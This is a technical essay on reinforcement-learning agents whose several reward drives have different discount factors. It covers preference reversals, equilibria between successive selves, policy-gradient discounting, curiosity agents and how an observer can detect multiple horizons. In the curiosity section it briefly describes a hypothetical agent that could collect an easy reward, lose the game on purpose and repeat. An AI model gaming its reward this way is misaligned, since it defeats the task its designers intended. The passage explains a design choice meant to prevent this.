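Pitis observes that the best plan must keep track of whether the agent has already played. A clock is enough to carry out the plan, though it doesn't satisfy his axioms. Feinberg and Shwartz show in *Mixed Criteria* that adding the date to the state turns a sum of drives into an ordinary problem with one discount factor. The conversion applies the largest discount factor to every drive and shrinks the other drives' rewards as the date advances to compensate. Here the common factor is 0.9, and the reward for playing on day n is 0.5 × (0.5/0.9)ⁿ, which is 0.50 on day 0, 0.28 on day 1 and 0.15 on day 2. The reward for a day of work is always 0.30. Standard theory then guarantees a deterministic optimal policy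 that uses only the state and the date.

As in the combined discount function, the drive with the largest factor eventually dominates. Feinberg and Shwartz prove that every finite problem has an optimal policy that depends on the date up to some step N and is stationary from then on. Once stationary, the policy chooses among the actions that are best for the drive with the largest factor. It uses the drive with the next largest factor only to break ties between those actions, and so on down the list.

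Carmon (2007), in *Markov Decision Processes with General Discount Functions*, a student project that Shwartz supervised, explains the construction:

1. Take the drive with the largest discount factor, γ₁, and solve the problem as if it were the only drive. In each state, list the actions that are optimal for it.
2. Find the smallest loss that this drive can suffer from a single action off the list.
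3. For each other drive, find the largest difference between the best and worst values it can get from any one state. Multiply this by (γ/γ₁)ⁿ, where γ is that drive's factor, and add up the results. The sum is the most that the other drives could gain from step n onwards, on the scale of the first drive's values. As soon as it is below the smallest loss, an optimal plan can't use any action off the list.
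4. If some state still has more than one listed action, the first drive is indifferent between the remaining policies. Drop it, allow only the listed actions and repeat the procedure with the next drive, starting no earlier than the step already reached.
5. When only one action is left in each state, or no drives are left, fix a stationary policy from the remaining actions. Then work out the earlier steps backwards from the point where it takes over.

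In the work-and-play problem, the work drive's only optimal action is to work, and a day of play reduces its value by 0.30. The play drive's value can range from 0 to 1, so the condition is (0.5/0.9)ⁿ < 0.30. The left side is 0.309 for n = 2 and 0.171 for n = 3, so the agent certainly works from day 3 onwards. Working backwards from there, the agent finds that it should play on day 0 and work on days 1 and 2. The construction gives a day by which the agent will have switched to work, but the agent may switch earlier, as it does here.

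Suppose the agent can also work at home, which gives the work drive the same 0.3 as the office and gives the play drive 0.1. Home and office tie on the work drive, so the play drive's 0.1 breaks the tie and the agent works at home forever. If working at home gives the work drive 0.299 instead, the agent still plays on day 0 and works at home on days 1 to 7, but it moves to the office for good on day 8. By then the play drive's 0.1 has shrunk too much to make up for the 0.001 that the work drive loses at home.

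Carmon shows that two stationary policies either have the same value at every discount factor or tie at only finitely many factors up to any limit below 1. He takes this to mean that ties are exceptional in most problems. They are probably common when drives value different things, because where the agent works makes no difference to the work drive's value at any discount factor. Near-ties can delay the step at which the policy becomes stationary, and this delay can grow without limit as the loss to the first drive approaches zero. With infinitely many states or actions, the smallest loss may be zero, in which case the construction fails. Under weak conditions, the agent can still get arbitrarily close to the optimum with a plan that eventually becomes stationary.

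### Where the result stops holding

Carmon and Shwartz (2008), in *Eventually-stationary policies for Markov decision models with non-constant discounting*, extend the theorem to some sums of infinitely many exponentials. The discount factors must form a decreasing list that starts below 1, and the sum must converge absolutely from some step onwards. The tie-breaking still ends after finitely many drives. If all the drives value the same reward and there are S states, two policies that tie at 2S − 1 different discount factors tie at all of them, so the remaining drives can't break the tie.

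Hyperbolic discounting falls outside this class because it mixes discount factors arbitrarily close to 1, so no single exponential comes to dominate. Carmon and Shwartz also construct a discount function for which no optimal policy ever becomes stationary. The function is exponential, except that every sixth step counts double. From a hub, the agent can take a short loop, which gives a reward of 3 and returns in two steps, or a long loop, which gives a reward of 4 and returns in four. With a discount factor of 0.45, the agent should take the long loop on each double step and the short loop when it returns, which brings it back in time for the next double step. It alternates forever, even though its discount weights fall at every step.

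A drive that doesn't discount can leave a committed agent with no best plan. *A Weighted Markov Decision Process* combines a discounted total with the long-run average reward per step, and shows that stationary policies can do worse than others, as they can with two discount factors. But Feinberg and Shwartz note that with this combination an optimal policy may not exist. Suppose the work drive counts only the average and gets a reward of 1 from each day of work. An agent that plays for n days and then works forever gets 1 − 0.5ⁿ from play and an average of 1 from work, so starting work a day later always raises the total. If the agent never starts, though, the average drops to 0.

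A designer may also want to guarantee a minimum value for one drive. In *Constrained Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Rewards*, a follow-up to the 1994 paper, the optimal policy again becomes stationary after some step if any policy can meet the constraints. Before that step it may need to randomize, but this adds no more extra actions than there are constraints. If the play drive's value must be at least 0.6, the work-and-play agent should play on day 0, play on day 1 with probability 0.4, and work from then on. Day 0 contributes 0.5 to the play drive's value, and day 1 adds an expected 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1. The constraint lowers the agent's total from 3.20 to 3.19.

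### Foresight as a game between selves

In the work-and-play problem, an agent without memory gains nothing from foresight. Foresight can help such an agent when today's choice determines which options it will have later. Lattimore and Hutter treat the agent's self at each step as a separate player in a game. Each self picks a single action and values rewards using the discount weights for its own age.

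In their example, the first self can take a reward of 4 and finish, or take 1 and leave the rest to the second self. The second self then chooses between a reward of 3 at once and a reward of 1 followed by 3. The first self weights the three steps 2, 1 and 2, while the second self weights the last two steps 3 and 1.

| Rewards received | Value to the first self | Value to the second self |
|---|---|---|
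| 4 | 8 | – |
| 1, then 3 | 5 | 9 |
| 1, then 1, then 3 | 9 | 6 |

A committed agent gets the rewards worth 9. A naive agent aims for them but ends up with 5, because its second self takes the 3. A sophisticated agent foresees this and settles for 8. It uses *backward induction*, working out what its last self will do, then what the self before that will do given that, and so on back to the start.

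The weights in this example are arbitrary, but a sum of drives can produce the same pattern. If two equally weighted drives with factors of 0.5 and 0.9 value the same reward, the agent plans today to pass up 7.3 tomorrow for 10 the day after, but tomorrow it takes the 7.3. If it can instead have 5.2 now, a naive agent declines because it expects to get the 10, which is worth 5.30 today. A sophisticated agent accepts because it foresees taking the 7.3, which is worth only 5.11 today.

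Maximizing with a different discount function can't always reproduce sophisticated behaviour. Lattimore and Hutter show this by lowering the tempting reward from 3 to 1. The second self then prefers to continue, so the first self can pass up the 4 and get the rewards of 1, 1 and 3, which are worth 9 to it. An agent that maximized a single weighted sum and made the same choice would not switch to the 4 when the tempting reward was 3, as the sophisticated agent does. To predict a sophisticated agent, an observer therefore has to know about rewards the agent never takes, such as the tempting 3.

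### Whether an equilibrium exists

Backward induction starts from the last step, so it cannot be used when there is no last step. Lattimore and Hutter prove that an equilibrium still exists if the agent has finitely many actions and observations, the rewards are bounded, and the expected value of the distant future shrinks to zero. This equilibrium is *sub-game perfect*, which means that no self can gain by changing its own action after any history, including histories the policy would never produce.

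The proof cuts off all rewards after some date t, so that backward induction works, and then moves t later and later, which gives one policy for each cut-off date. Because there are only finitely many ways to act over the first few steps, infinitely many of these policies agree on the first step, infinitely many of those also agree on the second, and so on. The actions they agree on at each step form a policy for the problem with no cut-off. If some self could gain by departing from this policy, it could also gain in a version with a distant enough cut-off, because rewards after the cut-off hardly matter to it. But backward induction rules out any such gain.

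The theorem covers a single stream of rewards, but the same reasoning works for a sum of discounted drives. For work and play, it gives the poor equilibrium. With any cut-off date, the agent plays every day until then, so the limiting policy is to play forever. The equilibria in which the agent works don't appear in any of the shortened problems.

An equilibrium may also fail to exist if the selves' choices can depend only on the current state. Ekeland and Lazrak recount that Peleg and Yaari found a simple problem with a fixed end where this happens, at least if the selves don't randomize. Goldman later showed that equilibria exist in such problems if the selves can respond to history.

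### Several equilibria with different payoffs

Lattimore and Hutter give an example with two equilibria. It uses the agent that looks only one step ahead and, when naive, passes up rewards of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on without ever collecting one. When this agent is sophisticated, its best action depends on what its next self will do. Moving on is better if the next self will collect, because the next reward is larger, but collecting is better if the next self will move on, because the rewards after that are too far away to count. Selves that collect must therefore alternate with selves that move on. The first self collects 1/2 in one equilibrium, while in the other it moves on and the second self collects 2/3.

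Lattimore and Hutter suggest that the first self could pick the equilibrium that suits it better, since it moves first. But the second self can then make the same argument for leaving the 3/4 to the third self. If each self reasons this way, the agent never collects anything, just like the naive one. Lattimore and Hutter concede that the choice between equilibria is a problem and see it as another reason to use time-consistent discounting. Naive agents have a related weakness when two plans tie, because the choice between them can affect what the agent gets after it re-plans.

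Several equilibria can exist even if the selves respond only to the current state and change their behaviour smoothly. Ekeland and Lazrak analyse this for the opening section's government, whose combined discount function is a mixture of two exponentials. Successive governments decide how much the country saves, and none can bind later ones. Time is continuous, so no government has an immediate successor. Ekeland and Lazrak therefore let each government control policy for a short interval, then shrink the interval to zero. A savings policy is an equilibrium if the current government can't improve on it in this limit, given that later governments will follow it.

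They find a range of equilibria that lead to different long-run levels of capital. Each government's best policy depends on what it expects later governments to do, and governments cannot coordinate those expectations. The range shrinks to a single level when the government discounts at the same rate as its citizens, so the multiplicity comes from the difference in discount rates. By contrast, Ekeland and Lazrak cite work by Harris and Laibson in which savers with uncertain incomes and borrowing limits have a unique smooth equilibrium, provided their discounting is close enough to exponential.

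Ekeland and Lazrak choose between the equilibria by asking which one successive governments would not want to renegotiate, and they select the policy with the highest long-run level of capital. This works because the governments in their model can agree on one of the equilibrium policies. The selves of the work-and-play agent can't reach such an agreement, because each would most like to play today and have the work start tomorrow.

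## What learning algorithms do with several discount factors

The agents described so far knew their options and could work out the best choice. A reinforcement learning program instead learns its policy from reward by trial and error, and its learning rule determines whether the weights on its drives reset or carry over. A designer can choose between the two without noticing, because the rules may differ by a single factor in one line of code.

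### Acting on summed value estimates

Many algorithms learn *action values*. The action value Q(s, a) is the discounted total that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. With several drives, the program can learn one such estimate per drive, each with its own reward and discount factor, and take the action with the largest weighted sum:

w₁Q₁(s, a) + w₂Q₂(s, a) + …

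Each Qᵢ measures value from the current step, so an agent that uses the same weights at every step has reset weights. In the work-and-play problem, this agent learns to play every day, like the naive agent.

The learning algorithm determines which future behaviour the agent's value estimates are based on. In *SARSA*, the target for each estimate is the current reward plus the discounted value of the action the agent actually takes next, so the estimates reflect the agent's real future behaviour. If learning converges, the policy chooses the best action in each state given that the agent will keep following that policy. This makes the policy an equilibrium for a sophisticated agent without memory. If no deterministic equilibrium of this kind exists, the algorithm may never settle on a fixed action in each state.

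*Q-learning* uses the value of the best next action instead. If each drive learns separately, its estimate is the value it would get if it alone controlled every later choice. The sum of these estimates can exceed even the value a naive agent assigns to its best plan. Suppose two equally weighted drives with discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9 value the same reward. The agent can take 5.5 now, or wait and choose tomorrow between 7.3 at once and 10 a day later. A naive agent takes the 5.5, because its best plan for waiting is worth only 5.30. With separate Q-learning, the estimate for waiting is 3.65 for the 0.5 drive, which would take the 7.3, and 8.1 for the 0.9 drive, which would take the 10. The average is about 5.88, so the agent waits, although no single plan is worth that much. Tomorrow it takes the 7.3, which is worth 5.11 today.

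### The factor in the policy gradient

*Policy gradient* methods adjust the policy directly. The policy's parameters determine the probability of each action, and the program repeatedly shifts the parameters in the direction that raises the expected discounted total, J.

Take one drive first. The action at step t can only affect rewards from step t onwards. Seen from the start, those rewards are worth γᵗRₜ + γᵗ⁺¹Rₜ₊₁ + …, which equals γᵗ times (Rₜ + γRₜ₊₁ + …). The expected value of the part in brackets is the action value at step t. The gradient is therefore

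∇J = E[ Σₜ γᵗ ψₜ Q(Sₜ, Aₜ) ]

Here E is an average over many runs, Sₜ and Aₜ are the state and action at step t, and ψₜ is the gradient of that action's log-probability. Moving the parameters along ψₜ makes the action more likely. Programs usually replace Q with the *advantage*, which is Q minus the average value of the state under the current policy. This reduces noise and leaves the expected gradient unchanged.

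The gradient of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the gradients. Writing Âᵢ for drive i's advantage at step t, we get

∇J = E[ Σₜ ψₜ (w₁γ₁ᵗÂ₁ + w₂γ₂ᵗÂ₂ + …) ]

The true gradient thus multiplies each drive's advantage by its carried-over weight. The factor γᵢᵗ is needed because the advantage discounts value from step t, while J discounts it from the start.

Most programs leave the factor out and use w₁Â₁ + w₂Â₂ + … at every step, which resets the weights. *Revisiting Estimation Bias in Policy Gradients for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) credits Thomas with first pointing out the omission, in 2014. In *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (2019), Nota and Thomas checked the eight policy gradient algorithms in a popular code library. None applied the factor, and only one of the accompanying papers mentioned leaving it out.

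With γ = 0.99, the factor multiplies the update from step 500 by less than 0.007, so the program would learn almost nothing from the later part of a long run. That may be why programmers leave it out, though Nota and Thomas regard the practical success of the resulting methods as an open question.

### Work and play under the two updates

Pitis doesn't train a policy gradient agent on the work-and-play problem, so the following results are calculated from his figures. They assume that both drives have a weight of 1, that the value estimates are exact, that the run never ends, and that the agent plays with the same probability p every day because it has no memory or clock.

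On any day, playing instead of working gains the play drive 0.5 and costs the work drive 0.3. With the factor, the gradient with respect to p is

(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5² + …) − (0.3 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.9² + …) = 1 − 3 = −2

The program lowers p until the agent always works, which maximizes the agent's total of 3 − 2p. Without the factor, every day contributes 0.5 − 0.3 = +0.2, so the program raises p until the agent always plays. The agent's total is then 1.00, the lowest any fixed p can give.

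Giving the agent a clock, so that it can learn a separate probability for each day, helps only if the program keeps the factor in its update. The update then follows the true gradient, which is +0.20 for day 0, −0.02 for day 1, −0.12 for day 2 and negative after that. The agent learns to play once and then work, which is the committed agent's plan. But the signal for day 1 is a tenth as strong as the signal for day 0, so noisy estimates could easily lead to an extra day of play. Without the factor, the update is +0.2 on every day, even with a clock.

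| Learning rule | Weights | Result without a clock | Result with a clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest sum of value estimates | reset | always play (1.00) | always play (1.00) |
| Policy gradient with the factor | carried over | always work (3.00) | play once, then work (3.20) |
| Policy gradient without the factor | reset | always play (1.00) | always play (1.00) |

What the agent learns also depends on when the program starts counting t. Many programs cut a long run into segments, and a program that restarts t from 0 in each segment also resets the weights. If the agent has no clock, the contributions from a three-step segment add up to 0.875 − 0.813, which is positive, so the agent still learns to play. With segments of four or more steps, the sum is negative and the agent learns to work.

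### Why the omission matters more with several drives

With a single drive, γᵗ multiplies the whole update at step t. Leaving it out changes that step's weight relative to other steps, but not which action the update favours there. *Analysis of On-policy Policy Gradient Methods under the Distribution Mismatch* (2025) proves that if the policy has separate parameters for each state, training without the factor still converges to the best achievable value. This result can't extend to drives with different factors, because the work-and-play agent has only one state and still learns the worst fixed policy.

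Nota and Thomas show what can go wrong with one drive when the policy can't treat every state separately. In one of their examples, the agent makes two choices in a row and must use the same probabilities for both. Action 1 gives a reward of 1 the first time and −2 the second time, and then leads to a reward of 100. Action 2 gives −1 and then 2, and leads to −100. The discount factor is 0, so the true gradient counts only the first choice and favours action 1. If the update omits this factor, the second choice counts too, and action 2's advantage there is twice as large as its disadvantage at the first choice. The program therefore learns always to take action 2. This is the worst policy both with and without discounting. Its undiscounted total reward is −99, compared with 99 for always taking action 1. A discount factor of 0 keeps the arithmetic simple, but they note that similar examples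 exist for factors of 0.99 and above.

They also prove that the update without the factor need not be the gradient of any objective. Their example is an agent that earns 1 only if it makes the right choice in each of two successive states. If the update were a gradient, a small increase in the first choice's parameter would change the second parameter's update by as much as the same increase in the second parameter would change the first's update. In the example, one of these effects is γ times the other, because the first choice is a step further from the reward. Multiplying the second choice's update by γ, as the true gradient does, makes the two effects equal. The proof covers exact updates on complete runs under the current policy, so it doesn't directly apply to a full algorithm such as PPO, a widely used policy gradient method that makes several adjustments on each batch of experience.

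Whether dropping the factor is a mistake also depends on what the designer wants. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) treats the usual update as a biased approximation to the gradient of the *undiscounted* total. *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2020) takes a similar view and attributes the bias to the discounted value estimates, not to the missing factor. On this reading, a designer may give two drives different discount factors only because those settings made learning easier, and not to make one drive more patient than the other.

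The work-and-play agent fits this reading. *A Deeper Look* recounts Thomas's result that, for a related method, leaving out the factor amounts to maximizing the average reward per step if the agent's policy doesn't affect which states it visits. The work-and-play agent meets this condition because it has only one state. Its average reward is 0.5p + 0.3(1 − p), and the derivative is the same 0.2 as before, so someone who cares only about average reward would want the agent to play every day. Work has the larger discounted total because the work drive's effective horizon is 10 days and the play drive's is 2.

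Averaging the agent's discounted *value* over time, which Pitis also considers, gives 3 − 2p and favours work. With one drive, average value and average reward always rank lasting policies the same way, because the average value is the average reward times the effective horizon. With several drives, each drive's average reward is multiplied by its own effective horizon, so the rankings can differ. A designer who switches between the two criteria may therefore end up with a different policy.

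### Curiosity with its own horizon

The best-known system with a separate discount factor for each reward comes from *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018). The paper trained agents on Atari games where random play hardly ever earns points. Each agent had an external reward, based on the game's points, and a curiosity reward for reaching unfamiliar situations.

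The curiosity reward comes from two neural networks. The first has random, fixed parameters and turns each screen into a list of numbers. The second learns to predict those numbers from the screens the agent has seen. Its error is large for unfamiliar screens and shrinks as they become familiar, so the error can serve as a reward for novelty.

The program learns a separate value estimate for each reward. By default, the discount factor is 0.999 for the external reward and 0.99 for the curiosity reward, which gives effective horizons of 1,000 and 100 steps. The external estimate counts rewards only until "game over", while the curiosity estimate continues into the next game. Burda and colleagues argue that if the curiosity estimate also stopped at "game over", the agent would be too cautious to try risky manoeuvres that might reveal a new room. If the external estimate also continued, the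 agent could collect an easy reward near the start, lose on purpose and repeat.

At every step, the program adds the two advantages, with a coefficient of 2 for the external reward and 1 for curiosity, and passes the sum to PPO. The coefficients don't change during the game, so the agent has reset weights.

Burda and colleagues compared discount factors on *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game that requires long sequences of moves between rewards. Raising the discount factor for external rewards from 0.99 to 0.999 while leaving the one for curiosity at 0.99 greatly improved the score. Raising the curiosity factor to 0.999 as well lowered the score. This was unexpected because agents trained on curiosity alone had explored more rooms with the higher factor.

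The comparison is weak evidence that the drives need different horizons, because it rests on five runs per setting, and when Burda and colleagues ran the best setting ten more times, they got very different results. They suggest that chance and small changes in the code might explain the difference, and recommend that later work use the newer figures. A longer horizon also implicitly gives rewards more weight. Raising the external factor to 0.999 makes a steady stream of points worth ten times as much, so the improvement might have come partly from the greater weight on points. The same change to the curiosity factor changes the weight less, because the program divides curiosity rewards by the typical variation in their discounted total, which usually grows with the horizon.

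Keeping two value estimates did not help by itself. When both rewards had a discount factor of 0.99 and stopped at "game over", a single estimate of their sum did slightly better. But the whole system was a clear advance at the time, averaging 8,152 points on the game, against 2,497 for PPO without curiosity and 4,753 for an average human player.

With these settings, an agent could reverse its preferences. Suppose it can get either a curiosity reward of 3 or an external reward of 1 that comes 100 steps later. By the reversal formula, its preference switches when the curiosity reward is about 56 steps away. At 60 steps, the curiosity reward is worth 1.64 and the external reward 1.70, so the agent would prefer the external reward. At 50 steps, the values are 1.82 and 1.72, so it would prefer the curiosity reward. This reversal would be hard to observe in a real game, because the curiosity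 reward also shrinks as the agent gets used to a place, and that could change the agent's course too.

Burda and colleagues describe one failure that resembles impatience. To finish the first level, the agent must save two keys for the last two doors, but it usually uses them earlier for an immediate reward. Burda and colleagues attribute this to too small a curiosity reward for saving the keys. Nothing suggests that the agent ever ranked saving them first, so the failure is not evidence that it abandoned a plan.

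### Many horizons for one reward

Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, instead gave an agent only one reward and had it learn the value of that reward at many discount factors simultaneously. A weighted sum of these estimates approximates the value under hyperbolic discounting, and the agent takes the action with the largest sum.

The first test of the method used a small environment called Pathworld, where the agent picks one of several paths. Path i takes i² steps and ends in a reward of i, so longer paths give larger rewards but less reward per step. On each run the agent faces a constant but unknown risk of dying at every step, as in Sozou's argument, and the resulting discount function is the hyperbola 1/(1 + 0.05t).

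The hyperbolic agent estimated the paths' values almost perfectly, with a mean squared error of 0.002, while the best agent with a single discount factor had an error of 0.566. The single-factor agent still chose the right path in this task, despite its worse estimates. The hyperbolic agent's advantage depended on how the risk was distributed. When Fedus and colleagues drew the risk uniformly from a range instead, the two agents' errors were 0.235 and 0.266, respectively.

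The agent makes only one decision per run in Pathworld, so a preference reversal can't show up. A small change would make one possible. Suppose the agent first has to walk down a 20-step corridor with the same risk of dying. At the start of the corridor, path 6 is worth 6/(1 + 0.05 × 56) = 1.58 and path 4 is worth 1.43, so the agent prefers path 6. At the end, an agent that applies the same hyperbolic weights again values path 6 at 2.14 and path 4 at 2.22, so it takes path 4.

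The second choice is a mistake, because an agent that has survived 20 steps should have lowered its estimate of the risk. It would then discount by 1/(1 + 0.025t) and value path 6 at 3.16 and path 4 at 2.86. The weights that Fedus and colleagues use are therefore correct only for the first decision in a run.

Fedus and colleagues then added their method to Rainbow, a strong Atari-playing program of the time, and tested it on 19 randomly chosen games. The hyperbolic agent did better than plain Rainbow on 14 of them. To find out why, they built a third agent that learned the same set of estimates but used only one of them to choose actions, so it discounted exponentially. It did nearly as well as the hyperbolic agent, and the difference was not significant.

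The gain therefore seems to have come from the extra training signal. The estimates share most of one neural network, and learning to predict reward at many horizons probably gives that network a more useful description of the game. Three runs per game may have been too few to detect a small benefit from hyperbolic discounting. Fedus and colleagues had no strong reason to expect one, because Atari games contain little of the uncertain risk that would make such discounting useful. The extra signal also combined badly with Rainbow's method of choosing which past experience to learn from, and the combination hurt performance in four of ten games in a further test.

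### Learned mixtures and combined rewards

More recent work also uses several horizons mainly to improve learning. In *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026) train an agent with ten discount factors between 0.5 and 1 on a single reward. A small network weights each factor's value estimate according to the current state. They use several horizons because the best one depends on the task. In their grid world, a factor of about 0.94 worked best when rewards were close together, and about 0.97 when they were more scattered.

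The agent learned three tasks in succession, with 4,000 episodes for each, and scored 36 to 40 points per episode, comparable to the best single discount factor for each task. The learned weights were less reliable. In the third task, they favoured the discount factors that work well there in only four runs, and less suitable ones in five others. The agent still collected the main reward, worth 36 of the 40 available points, in every run.

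These weights change from state to state, so they are neither reset nor carried over in the usual sense. Whether the agent is time-consistent depends on how well training succeeds. The network adjusts its weights to make the combined estimate satisfy a Bellman equation with a discount factor of 1. If the estimate did so exactly, it would be an ordinary undiscounted value, and the agent would have no reason to overturn its plans. One exact solution is to put all the weight on the estimate whose factor is 1. In the first task, however, the network gave more weight to estimates with shorter horizons, presumably because the agent could learn them more accurately. The combined estimate then satisfies the equation only approximately, so the agent may still reverse its plans.

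Designers with several goals can also add up the rewards before discounting them. In their coupon system, Wang and colleagues reward growth in a user's orders, both absolute and relative to the previous period, and penalize unusually generous discounts. They rescale these three quantities, add them into a single reward and apply one discount factor to it. All three goals share that factor, even where it varies from state to state, so adding them up causes no inconsistency.

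A small arXiv search for papers since 2025 that give each reward component its own discount factor found none in ten results, too few to show that nobody is working on it. Burda, Fedus and Samiei, each with colleagues, built agents that could in principle reverse their preferences, but they measured scores, rooms explored and the accuracy of value estimates. None of them reports a test in which a trained agent ranks the same two rewards, each due at a fixed time, when both are far off and again when they are near.

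## Detecting several horizons from the outside

An observer can run such a test using only the agent's choices, whether the agent is a person, an animal or a program. The test could reveal that the agent has several drives with different discount factors, that its discount function is *curved* (on a logarithmic scale, where an exponential is a straight line), or that its preferences reverse as time passes. An agent with reset weights and a reward that all its drives value has all three properties, but each can occur alone. With carried-over weights, the agent has several drives and a curved discount function but never reverses its preferences. Conversely, many of the inconsistent students in Halevy's experiment changed their choices although their preferences on each date were stationary.

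### Estimating the discount curve

The observer starts by offering the agent 10 units now or a larger amount after some delay, and varies the larger amount until the agent is indifferent. Real agents answer inconsistently near this point, so a better method is to offer many amounts and find the one at which the agent waits half the time. If the agent is indifferent between 10 now and 20 in three steps, D(3) = 10/20 = 0.5. Repeating this at several delays gives an estimate of the whole discount curve.

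This assumes that 20 units are worth twice as much to the agent as 10. If value instead grows with the square root of the amount, each estimated discount will be the square of the true one. A discount factor of 0.9 will then look like 0.81, but an exponential curve will still look exponential.

The observer then fits an exponential, a hyperbola and a mixture of exponentials to the estimates. Suppose the agent has two equally weighted drives with factors of 0.5 and 0.9 that value the same reward, and the observer measures the agent's discount curve without error at delays of 1, 2, 3, 5 and 10 steps. The table shows the best single exponential for those five points, with a factor of 0.765, and a hyperbola with k = 0.45. The last two rows are predictions for delays the observer didn't measure.

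| Delay | Agent's true D(t) | Single exponential | Hyperbola |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.765 | 0.690 |
| 2 | 0.530 | 0.585 | 0.526 |
| 3 | 0.427 | 0.448 | 0.426 |
| 5 | 0.311 | 0.262 | 0.308 |
| 10 | 0.175 | 0.069 | 0.182 |
| 20 | 0.061 | 0.005 | 0.100 |
| 50 | 0.003 | 0.000 | 0.043 |

The exponential clearly fails, but the hyperbola is within about 0.01 of the agent's true discount function at every measured delay. With realistic noise, nobody could tell the hyperbola from the true function using these data. They differ noticeably only at long delays. At a delay of 20 steps, the agent wants about 164 units in place of 10 now, while the hyperbola predicts 100.

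Even a perfect fit wouldn't show how many drives the agent has. A hyperbola is a mixture of infinitely many exponentials, so two drives and infinitely many drives fit the data up to ten steps about equally well. A single drive that discounts hyperbolically also fits the data. In *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations*, Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2009) built a learning model out of many small agents, each with its own exponential discount factor, and the model as a whole discounted hyperbolically.

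A mixture of two exponentials has three adjustable numbers (two discount factors and a weight), while a hyperbola has one. The mixture will usually fit better even when it is wrong, so the observer should compare the two models on delays that were not used for fitting.

Detection is easier if the drives value different things. In the earlier example with food and money, each curve alone looks exponential, but the difference between them is good evidence of two drives and is enough to predict reversals between the rewards.

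### Asking again later

To find out whether the agent reverses, the observer has to ask about the same dated rewards at two different times. Suppose the two-drive agent can have 8 units in ten steps or 10 units in eleven, and plans to wait for the 10. When the 8 becomes available, the agent takes it if it has reset weights and still waits if it has carried-over weights. Both agents give identical answers at the first step for every delay, so questions asked only at that step can't distinguish them.

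The observer should include pairs that the fitted curve predicts will not reverse. The curve predicts that this agent will always wait if the smaller reward is 6 and never wait if it is 9.5. If those choices change too, the agent's preferences are drifting or its answers are noisy. The agent also shouldn't learn anything relevant between the two questions. For example, an animal that has seen its food survive for ten days has a reason to discount differently.

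### Other causes of the same pattern

Averaging over different agents can create a curve that none of them has. If one person discounts exponentially at 0.5 and another at 0.9, the average of their curves is the two-drive curve in the table, though neither person is present-biased. Jackson and Yariv warn economists about this because estimating the preferences of a "representative" member of a varied population amounts to averaging. Fitting each individual separately avoids the problem. The same applies to one program's answers if its patience depends on how the question is worded.

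A discount factor that varies at random can produce both a non-exponential discount curve and preference reversals, as in the model of *Competitive Credit and Present Bias* (2026). Suppose an agent's factor for the next day is 0.5 or 0.9 with equal probability, drawn afresh each day. It expects an average factor of 0.7 on later days. On an impatient day, it gives the next three days weights of 0.5, 0.35 and 0.245, which is quasi-hyperbolic discounting. If it can choose between 6 units and 10 units a day later, it plans to wait, but takes the 6 if the day of the choice is impatient. If the earlier reward is 8 instead, it plans to take the 8, but waits if that day is patient. Its reversals therefore go in both directions. An agent that sums drives valuing the same reward switches only towards the earlier option, so the observer should count reversals in each direction.

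An agent may also fail to consider later consequences at all, and it may look one step ahead on some decisions and further on others. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore estimates limited planning separately from the discount factor. Suppose an agent with a single factor of 0.95 counts only immediate rewards on 30 per cent of its decisions. Its average weight on a reward t steps away is 0.7 × 0.95ᵗ, the same as for the quasi-hyperbolic agent with β = 0.7. The observer can tell the two apart by asking the same question many times. If the choice is 8 now or 10 a step later, the limited planner waits 70 per cent of the time, while the quasi-hyperbolic agent always takes the 8.

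Experiments with money have a further problem, because people don't have to spend a payment on the day they receive it. Jackson and Yariv note that people with savings or credit can shift spending between dates, so their choices may reflect the interest rate they face more than their patience.

### People choosing for a group

Jackson and Yariv avoided this problem in the experiment described earlier, in which people chose for a group. They assigned each group member a discount factor that only determined the cash value of that member's tokens. A member with a factor of 0.9 got 1 cent for a token of the first colour, 0.9 cents for the second and 0.81 cents for the third.

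In one pair of questions, two members had discount factors of 0.2 and 0.9, and a third got the same amount whatever the subject chose. The subject first chose between 105 tokens of the first colour and 160 of the second, then between 105 of the second colour and 160 of the third.

| Option | Member with factor 0.2 | Member with factor 0.9 | Third member | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 105 of the first colour | 105 | 105 | 80 | 290 |
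| 160 of the second colour | 32 | 144 | 80 | 256 |
| 105 of the second colour | 21 | 95 | 80 | 196 |
| 160 of the third colour | 6 | 130 | 80 | 216 |

More than a third of the subjects picked the 105 in the first question and the 160 in the second, the choices that maximize the total. Jackson and Yariv found that three-quarters of subjects were present-biased, and random answers over several such pairs would almost never produce that many.

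Most subjects saw only the cash values, so they didn't have to discount anything themselves. Jackson and Yariv ran extra sessions that showed the tokens and discount factors, and the choices were statistically indistinguishable from those in the main sessions. Across all 38 questions, just under a third of subjects acted as if they cared only about the total. The others also disliked unequal payments, most only slightly. Concern for equality can affect the result, since the 105 gives the first two members equal amounts in the first question but not in the second.

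The experiment shows that people produce a curved discount function when they combine the interests of others whose discount factors differ. It doesn't show that a person has several drives, because the experimenters supplied those discount factors. It also doesn't show a reversal, because every choice was a one-off, as Millner and Heal object.

### Brain imaging and dopamine neurons

Brain imaging might show the drives directly. Jackson and Yariv cite *Separate Neural Systems Value Immediate and Delayed Monetary Rewards* (McClure, Laibson and colleagues, 2004), which argued that people have two valuation systems. Some brain regions, including the ventral striatum, were more active when one of the payments on offer was immediate. Parts of the prefrontal and parietal cortex responded to choices at all delays. These two systems resemble the pair of drives behind quasi-hyperbolic discounting,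 one of which values only what is available now.

Kable and Glimcher (2007), in *The neural correlates of subjective value during intertemporal choice*, found evidence for a single system. Activity in the ventral striatum and related regions followed the overall value each person placed on a delayed payment, as estimated from that person's choices. Such a system would also respond more strongly to immediate payments, because people value them more. This is a good objection to the two-system interpretation, but it doesn't rule out several drives. An agent that chooses by a sum has to compute the sum somewhere, and activity there would follow overall value however many drives contributed to it. Both experiments bear on whether people have several drives, but neither tested for reversals.

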